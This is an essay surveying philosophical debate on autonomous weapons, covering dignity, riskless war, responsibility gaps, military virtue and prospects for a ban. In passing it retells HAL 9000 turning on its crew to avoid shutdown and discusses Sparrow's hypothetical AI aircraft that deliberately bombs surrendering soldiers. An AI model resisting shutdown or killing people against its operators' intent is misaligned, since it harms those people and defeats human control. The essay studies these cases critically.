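Johnson and Axinn think it is wrong for a machine to attack a person, even if a good soldier would have attacked the same person. They compare a robot to a high-tech mousetrap, which is acceptable for catching a mouse, but they argue that killing a person with a machine violates human dignity. Reichberg and Syse connect this with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that hostility in war is a relation between persons. On this view, a soldier attacks an enemy as someone who is himself trying to kill and who can understand why he is a target, so the soldier treats him as a person even while killing him. A machine cannot take part in such a relation.

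One reply is that war stopped being like this long ago. Roadside bombs, booby traps and high-altitude bombing are just as impersonal as autonomous weapons, and few people want to ban them for that reason. Many combatants also regard their enemies as terrorists or criminals rather than fellow professionals.

Reichberg and Syse add an objection of their own to an exception that Johnson and Axinn make. Johnson and Axinn allow *defensive* autonomous weapons, such as air defences or gun turrets that fire on anyone who enters a forbidden zone, provided the zone has been well announced. Reichberg and Syse argue that if a warning makes killing by machine acceptable, the battlefield is simply a larger forbidden zone, because combatants in a publicly known war also know that they become targets when they step onto it.

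Johnson and Axinn could reply that people can stay out of a fenced area, while a conscript cannot stay out of a war. But an officer may order a conscript across the fence, and the turret will still kill him. Besides, this reply is about whether the victim had a choice. If killing by machine were an affront to human dignity in itself, a warning sign would not make it acceptable, just as it would not make torture acceptable.

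Leonard Kahn takes the worry about dignity seriously but rejects a complete prohibition. Under the alternative, which Kahn calls restrictionism, an attack in a just war respects basic human dignity if and only if it meets four conditions:

- it is militarily necessary;
- it distinguishes combatants from non-combatants;
- it does not target non-combatants;
- it keeps incidental harm to non-combatants to a minimum.

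Kahn argues from a series of imagined cases. An officer in a just war must capture Point Delta, and the only soldiers available will probably attack civilians. Advanced autonomous weapons would be far less likely to do so. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapons, and must use them if taking Point Delta would also prevent mass atrocities. In the last case, a well-behaved company of soldiers is also available, but the machines are still better at telling fighters from civilians. Kahn thinks the officer must then choose the machines, unless there is some other reason not to.

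Sending a machine may still express contempt for the enemy soldiers, as if they were vermin. Kahn grants this for the sake of argument, but says the contempt violates only "non-basic" dignity, because an attitude alone does not take away anyone's ability to direct their own life. Failing to protect civilians violates basic dignity, which Kahn gives priority. Kahn admits to stating this ranking rather dogmatically, and someone who shares Johnson and Axinn's intuition will not accept that being killed like vermin is the lesser wrong.

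Kahn's four conditions also omit proportionality. An attack may be necessary and cause as little incidental harm as possible, yet still kill far too many civilians for what it achieves. Proportionality should be a fifth condition, although the comparison with a responsible combatant presumably implies it. The machines in the examples were imaginary. Kahn wrote in July 2022 that there were few if any settings in which one could expect autonomous weapons to discriminate better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

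Sparrow tries to avoid disputes about what dignity is by appealing to public revulsion. What counts as respectful depends partly on convention, as with the treatment of corpses, and Sparrow thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill is deeply disrespectful. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, doubts the evidence for this. In a 2013 American survey, 55% opposed such weapons, but nobody asked them why. In a 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch, about 61% were opposed, and two-thirds of those said that machines should not be allowed to kill. So about 40% of all respondents might feel something like revulsion.

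Dean thinks that even if the feeling were universal, it would give only a weak reason against the weapons. Suppose a nation believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks its enemies not to use copper ammunition. If other ammunition works equally well, the enemies have some reason to agree, even if the belief is superstitious. If copper would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, that benefit outweighs the reason to agree. Dean's conclusion doesn't answer Johnson and Axinn's stronger claim that killing by machine is wrong whatever the public feels about it.

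Both articles appear in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, the collection edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023). In its introduction, which Syse co-wrote, the editors call the effect of AI on ideas of dignity and respect in military settings "particularly problematic". That is compatible with the 2021 chapter, which criticizes one argument from dignity but does not dismiss the concern about dignity.

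### War without risk

The fourth objection starts from the moral equality of combatants, the political theorist Michael Walzer's term for the idea that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties whichever side's cause is just. If an enemy soldier is not guilty of starting the war, something else must make it permissible to kill him. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that each side may kill in self-defence because each puts the other in danger. On this view, a side that fights only with robots loses its right to kill because it puts none of its own soldiers in danger. Reichberg and Syse also cite Shane Riza, a US Air Force officer, who worries that the honour of the military profession depends on soldiers accepting risk.

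This leads to what Paul Kahn calls the paradox of riskless warfare. Every army tries to make itself safe from the enemy, but if it succeeds, it is no longer morally permitted to fight.

One solution is to count the defence of other people as well as self-defence. If a drone crew, safe in another country, destroy a column of tanks heading for an undefended town, they are defending the town, though not themselves. Paul Kahn's argument is more persuasive when a powerful state attacks people who threaten neither its soldiers nor anybody else. But such an attack is already wrong because there is no threat, and sending soldiers to share the danger would not make it right.

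Arkin replies that robots might one day fight only other robots. Reichberg and Syse think this is unlikely to end bloodshed. Unless both sides agree that whoever loses the robot battle will surrender, the losers will keep fighting with people, who will then face the winners' machines.

They also report a reply from James Cook, who warns against romanticising risk and death in war. He argues that armed forces should use technology if it can protect soldiers better and make attacks more accurate, and that this is compatible with the moral equality of combatants. Biggar agrees that fairness does not require an equally well-equipped enemy, since the aim is to overwhelm the enemy where he is weakest. He adds that drone pilots were safe during the war in Afghanistan only because the enemy had no long-range missiles, and that pilots flying drones over Russia would be less safe.

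A more radical reply is to reject moral equality altogether. The philosopher Jeff McMahan and other "revisionists" argue that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are not the moral equals of those who resist them. On this view, Reichberg and Syse note, the just side may fight without any risk to itself, as long as it aims only at combatants. The danger is that nearly every side thinks its own cause is just. In a 2019 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans took the revisionist view, and many would let soldiers on the just side go unpunished for a war crime against non-combatants. Walzer replied that different questions might have produced different answers. Revisionist philosophers still generally want the law to bind both sides equally.

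In a 2015 chapter, "The Moral Equality of Combatants", Syse takes a position between the two camps. He thinks it makes little practical sense to blame individual soldiers for the cause of the war they fight in, and just as little theoretical sense to call the two sides' soldiers fully equal. The philosopher Seumas Miller also takes a middle position. He denies that just and unjust combatants are moral equals, but accepts a limited equality based on reciprocity, in which each may normally shoot the other on sight once the fighting has begun. Reichberg (2013), in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, found that the traditional just-war theorists never expressly developed the idea of full equality.

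Syse's position leaves open whether riskless killing is permissible, but it suggests that any rule on autonomous weapons should be the same for both sides. If soldiers cannot be expected to judge whether their cause is just, a rule that let only the just side use such weapons would not help them.

### What safety demands of soldiers

Rebera and Wood think there is good reason to reject Paul Kahn's strong claims, and ask instead what happens to military virtue when soldiers become much safer. Sparrow had argued that pilots of remote drones have little need for courage, loyalty, honour or mercy. Rebera and Wood answer that courage includes overcoming the fear of disgrace or of letting comrades down, and that soldiers can be loyal to people far away. They add that it is not dishonourable to attack someone who cannot shoot back, since soldiers may fire on a fleeing enemy who has not surrendered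 and could regroup.

They add that such fears are old. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers", yet military virtue survived. Many drone pilots also face danger themselves, and those near the front in Ukraine face it almost constantly.

According to Rebera and Wood, however, people can fairly demand more of a pilot thousands of kilometres away than of a soldier under fire. The soldier has seconds to decide and may be killed for hesitating, while the pilot can often wait, look again and ask a colleague. So people should forgive fewer of the pilot's mistakes. Rebera and Wood acknowledge that people can still die if the pilot waits when the target is about to attack someone else.

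Rebera and Wood's account of how safety affects the ethics of killing is better than Paul Kahn's, because it treats safety as a reason for more care. But it fits remotely piloted drones better than autonomous weapons, though they mean it to cover both. An autonomous weapon has no pilot who can wait and look again, so the higher standard has to apply to the people who set its task, perhaps days earlier and without having seen anyone the weapon would kill.

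## Accountability, military training and a ban

Rebera and Wood argue that people who kill without risk to themselves should take more care. For autonomous weapons, this requirement means little unless we can identify who failed to take that care. Reichberg and Syse regard AI as only a tool, which puts the blame on the people behind it. They don't defend this view at length, and some philosophers think it fails for machines that learn.

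### The responsibility gap

When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people trace the error to its designer, owner or controller. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* credits Andreas Matthias with the argument that learning machines undermine this practice, because nobody programs them to act in a particular way. Matthias thought people had to either accept such machines, along with harms for which nobody is responsible, or do without them.

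In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes further details that the soldiers have laid down their weapons and threaten nobody, and that the machine made no targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow finds nobody to try in the pilot's place, because the designers built the machine to act in ways they could not predict, the commander did not order the crime, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concludes that armies should not use weapons likely to kill in this way.

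### Who could have prevented the strike

The example says little about what anyone knew beforehand, which makes a large difference to who is to blame.

The designers could not predict this particular strike, but they knew that they had built something unpredictable. If the weapon ignored a white flag once in every fifty trials and the company left this out of the manual, the designers knew of the danger and could have prevented the deaths by fixing the fault or reporting it. If they never tested how the weapon responded to surrender, they were negligent, because soldiers surrender in most wars. They could also have stopped it from learning after its final test. They have a good excuse only if they tested its response to surrender thoroughly and disclosed the results, and the weapon still failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

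Sparrow compares the commander to an officer whose subordinate disobeys. Even this comparison does not excuse every commander, because military law can hold officers liable for crimes they should have foreseen and failed to prevent. A commander who had read about the white flags and knew the enemy unit was out of food should have expected a surrender and kept the weapon away.

How responsible an operator on the loop is depends mainly on how much time they had. Someone with a clear picture and thirty seconds to veto the attack is about as guilty as an officer who watches a gunner take aim at prisoners and says nothing. An operator with two seconds and a blurred radar image could not have stopped it. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes a drone that clears a room ahead of a team of soldiers, judges in a split second that someone inside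 is a combatant, and kills them. The drone combines radar and laser measurements faster than its commander can follow, and Smith thinks it unreasonable to expect the commander to step in. An operator who is out of the loop can be held responsible only for what they knew at launch.

In most versions of Sparrow's story, at least one person did something wrong. The responsibility gap remains when the tests were good, the commander was careful and the operator was powerless. Even then, there is a risk that a court will blame the operator as the person closest to the killing.

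### Replies to Sparrow

Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy to be mere instruments and too little to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that this comparison undermines his position. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them kill, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for those killings. Giving a weapon to someone who is almost competent to use it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for the result.

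Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in which someone may be responsible for a death but nobody deserves blame. They compare a weapon to a bridge. If an engineer puts too much sand in the concrete, or a driver takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, that person is to blame for the collapse. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building it to survive such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They argue that regulators should likewise decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be, engineers should build it to that standard, and commanders should use it only in the conditions it was built for. If they all do so, there may still be wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame.

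This would be a poor answer if it let an army protect its own soldiers by endangering foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show when shifting risk is fair. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk for a million people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. Those people could fairly object. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths and makes nobody worse off. Replacing soldiers with robots resembles the second policy, provided the robots put enemy civilians at less risk than human troops would. Simpson and Müller also require the risk to be as low as technology allows.

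The comparison assumes the war would have happened anyway. If Asaro is right that robots make it easier for leaders to start wars, some of those civilians would not have been at risk without them. Simpson and Müller also liken blameless deaths to deaths from lightning, but *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* points out that people choose to switch a drone on. Simpson and Müller can partly accept this. In another of their examples, a drug company that did nothing wrong may still owe compensation for a rare side effect. A state could likewise owe compensation to the families of the soldiers its machine bombed.

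Smith treats compensation as one part of a larger scheme that separates criminal charges, civil damages, harm to a career and public disgrace. Smith asks how institutions should divide accountability, rather than who is really to blame. After an unlawful strike, for example, the manufacturer might pay the victims while the commander loses a promotion. To find a fair division, Smith borrows John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing the rules without knowing what position one will hold. Someone who might turn out to be either a defence executive or a new lieutenant would not choose rules that put all the blame on the lieutenant, or none of it.

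Smith teaches at the US Naval Academy, where future officers learn that preventing atrocities is their responsibility. Defence consultants showed Smith the computer simulations used to help decide which weapons those officers will get, and the simulations included no civilians.

Smith's scheme would probably prevent more deaths than searching for one culprit, since it gives people with time and money a reason to be careful. But it does not really answer Sparrow's question about a trial, because a war crimes conviction generally requires a guilty mind, and institutions cannot create one by agreeing on how to share the costs.

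The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus also denies that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He argues that people who deploy a weapon they cannot fully predict are responsible for the risk they impose, and should be judged on whether that risk was permissible. He still objects to autonomous weapons because they remove a soldier's ability to decide at the last moment not to shoot.

### Whether AI agents are still tools

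Reichberg and Syse treated AI as a tool partly because they expected it to stay specialised, but this reason is now much weaker. In 2026 people give AI agents a goal and leave them for hours to plan the steps, write and run software, and correct their own mistakes.

Reichberg and Syse also give a better reason in the chapter, which is that agency "in the proper sense" includes self-awareness and the ability to set goals. Today's agents choose many intermediate goals, but a person normally supplies the overall task. Simpson and Müller tentatively draw a similar line, at the ability to decide on one's own ends. By that standard, an agent that planned an entire air campaign on a general's instructions would still be a tool.

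A machine can keep the goal that people gave it and still choose a means that they would never have accepted. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Syse retells in the essay for NTVA, HAL 9000 turns on its crew because they plan to switch it off, which it takes to be a danger to the mission.

Even if AI acquired goals of its own, the people who armed it would still be responsible for doing so. Kony is responsible for arming child soldiers, even though they were not tools. Reichberg and Syse's conclusion about human responsibility is therefore more secure than their premise that AI is a tool. They qualify that premise themselves at the end of the chapter, where they write that working with AI is more than an encounter between a user and a tool, because the system can make decisions that seem better than the user's own.

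### Deskilling and the turn to virtue

This is why Reichberg and Syse turn to virtue ethics. They argue that automation makes virtue more important to armed forces, because AI puts pressure on the skills that make someone fit to serve or command. Soldiers who leave their judgement to a machine may lose it, which is what they mean by deskilling. They are replying to the view, for which they cite Marcus Schulzke, that automation makes virtue less important because machines can follow rules but cannot have virtues.

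Virtue can still matter in people even if Schulzke's point about machines is true. For example, a rule can stop a weapon from firing within 200 metres of any hospital on its map, but somebody still has to notice when the map is three weeks old and the hospital has moved.

Reichberg and Syse end with questions instead of a training programme. They ask which human qualities must still guide decisions in war, and whether the Stoic ideal of calm undervalues fear, doubt and remorse. They also ask whether an AI that can talk can be trusted as a partner in the dialogue through which, in the Socratic tradition, people develop good judgement, and whether courage, moderation and prudence change when soldiers work with AI.

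Syse and Cook offer some answers to the last of these. They follow Plato's *Laches* in defining courage as knowing what one ought to fear. An operator far from the front may have little reason to fear death, but should fear launching something that nobody in the unit understands. In Plato's *Charmides*, moderation has a lot to do with knowing one's own limits. Syse and Cook think that weapons that make their users feel both safe and all-powerful put this virtue at risk.

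Syse and Cook's examples of prudence come from people who distrusted their equipment. One of them interviewed commanders of warships with Aegis, an air-defence system that can run in autonomous mode, and found them very reluctant to use that mode except in the most contested waters. They also discuss Stanislav Petrov, who doubted the Soviet missile warning of 1983 partly because he thought a real American attack would involve more missiles. An officer trained only to read the screen, without Petrov's knowledge of nuclear strategy, would have had less reason to question the warning.

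One correct hunch does not show how often officers should overrule their instruments. Syse and Cook concede that a wrong hunch would have been disastrous for the Soviet Union. They want training to teach soldiers when to trust a system and when to override it, and they warn that too much caution can also lead to deaths.

Syse and Cook argue that armed forces need good storytellers who can explain what a technology does in terms that soldiers and politicians understand. One of them once walked into a restaurant with his daughter and thought it looked familiar. She told him to check Google, which had recorded his visit almost exactly a year before. He had agreed to this by ticking a box, but nobody had explained in plain terms what that meant. Syse and Cook suggest, perhaps not entirely seriously, that every maker of high-technology weapons should have a "chief storytelling officer". A manufacturer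 seems the wrong employer, since it has a product to sell. A storyteller who worked for the army's testers would have less reason to leave out awkward details, such as how a weapon responds to white flags.

Syse and Cook think "explainable AI" in the strict sense, with full explanations of how the software works, is unrealistic and should not hold back development. They ask instead for tests that give high confidence in what a system will do with a given input, and for commanders who keep checking. When AI identifies a tank as a possible target, a person usually has time to examine the suggestion. When a hypersonic missile is approaching a ship, the crew may have to rely on the machine, but the commander should still be able to explain afterwards why they switched it on.

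### How institutions can weaken moral judgement

Better training may not be enough if the military changes as an institution. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who brought the idea of moral deskilling into this debate, fears that soldiers far from the fighting will never develop the moral skills that war demands. They would then have little wisdom to draw on when supervising machines.

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) replies that this treats military virtue as something learned only in war. Vallor's own example of moral skill is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between US troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a boy scout and active in his church. Besides, if only soldiers could judge what soldiers do, it would be hard to justify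 civilian control of the armed forces.

Hovd locates the danger in institutions. An officer's moral habits may suit an army that can carry out ten strikes a month but be inadequate in one that can carry out a thousand. Similarly, when the American professional basketball league widened the area near the basket in 1951 and again in 1964 to limit the dominance of very tall players, those players became less effective although they hadn't changed. Hovd applies this argument to the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, which the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, defended as limited and proportionate. Hovd objects that judging the technology in isolation leaves out the scale of its use, including the harm to civilians who live under armed drones.

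This is a useful addition to the discussion of proportionality, which usually focuses on single attacks. But Thompson's story also gives Vallor some support. Thompson could intervene because he was flying over the village. Someone with the same upbringing who supervised forty machines from another country might not find out about a massacre until it was over.

### Duties before a weapon is used

Other people make most of the important decisions before a lieutenant has two seconds to veto an attack. In the 2024 chapter, Reichberg and Syse call for rigorous testing from the early stages of design. They also say that soldiers' experience of training with a system should be reported to its designers, so that they can modify it. They rightly treat accidents separately from deliberate misuse, because testing can make a weapon more reliable but can't stop an unjust ruler from misusing it.

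Regan and Davidovic (2023), in an article Syse edited on just preparation for war, bring such precautions into the just-war tradition. They argue that a state must test an AI-enabled weapon and review its legality before deploying it. The state must also avoid developing the weapon in a way that frightens rivals into rushing out untested ones. The second duty is harder to meet, because test results that would reassure a rival might also help the rival defeat the weapon.

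Much of this research is connected with PRIO. Its project *Warring with Machines*, which Reichberg led from 2020 to 2023, studied the soldiers who serve alongside AI and how to keep lines of human responsibility clear. Syse, Hovd and Vallor were among its members. The current project on Syse's list, PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, began in January 2025 under Jovana Davidovic and Reichberg. It examines systems from development to use and aims to produce risk-assessment tools for manufacturers, military buyers and investors.

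As part of the current project, Davidovic published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to PRIO (2025), it criticises vague demands for "meaningful human control" and argues that policymakers should specify why they want people involved, what kind of involvement they want, and what the policy covers. If the aim is accuracy, a person who makes more mistakes than the machine may only do harm. If the aim is to have someone who can answer for the attack, that person needs enough time and information to refuse it, or they will only be a scapegoat.

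### Whether to ban the weapons

In the NTVA essay, Syse writes that few international law experts would see much merit in a total ban on AI in war. He considers such a ban completely unrealistic. It would also mean losing humanitarian benefits, since machines can clear mines and scout dangerous ground in place of people, and can make targeting more accurate.

Syse still worries about losing control, whether because people give a system too much authority or because an enemy interferes with it. Carelessness or an ordinary malfunction could do as much damage as an enemy. Syse compares the situation to that of a hotel receptionist whose computer has frozen and who can do nothing until a specialist arrives. He thinks people underestimate how vulnerable they become as they rely more on advanced software. The worst case he imagines is the mistaken launch of a weapon of mass destruction.

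Mine clearance is a good reason not to ban all military AI, but it doesn't justify allowing autonomous weapons, because a treaty could prohibit robots that find and attack people while still permitting those that clear mines. Syse does not discuss this narrower ban in the essay. The 2021 chapter mostly leaves legal regulation aside, and Syse and Cook call for new international rules with real enforcement but don't say which weapons the rules should prohibit. Still, both of Syse's worries are most serious for weapons that can fire without a person's approval, so they support strict limits on such weapons, though not necessarily a ban.

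Even a narrower ban may be difficult to achieve. In 2015 Simpson and Müller cited the 1997 Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel landmines as evidence that states can agree to give up a weapon. They added that a weapon is easier to give up before a state has it, and states already have some kinds of autonomous weapon. Compliance would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count landmines, but a Patriot battery looks much the same in manual mode as in auto-fire mode.

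Syse and Cook are hopeful partly because they think rivals who all fear the danger may find a shared interest in restraint, as with nuclear disarmament. But fear can also make an arms race worse, since a state afraid of falling behind has a reason to cut its testing short.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had produced no binding rules by May 2025. That month, the Austrian ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter urged states to agree on such rules by 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus, was due to report to a treaty review conference in November 2026.
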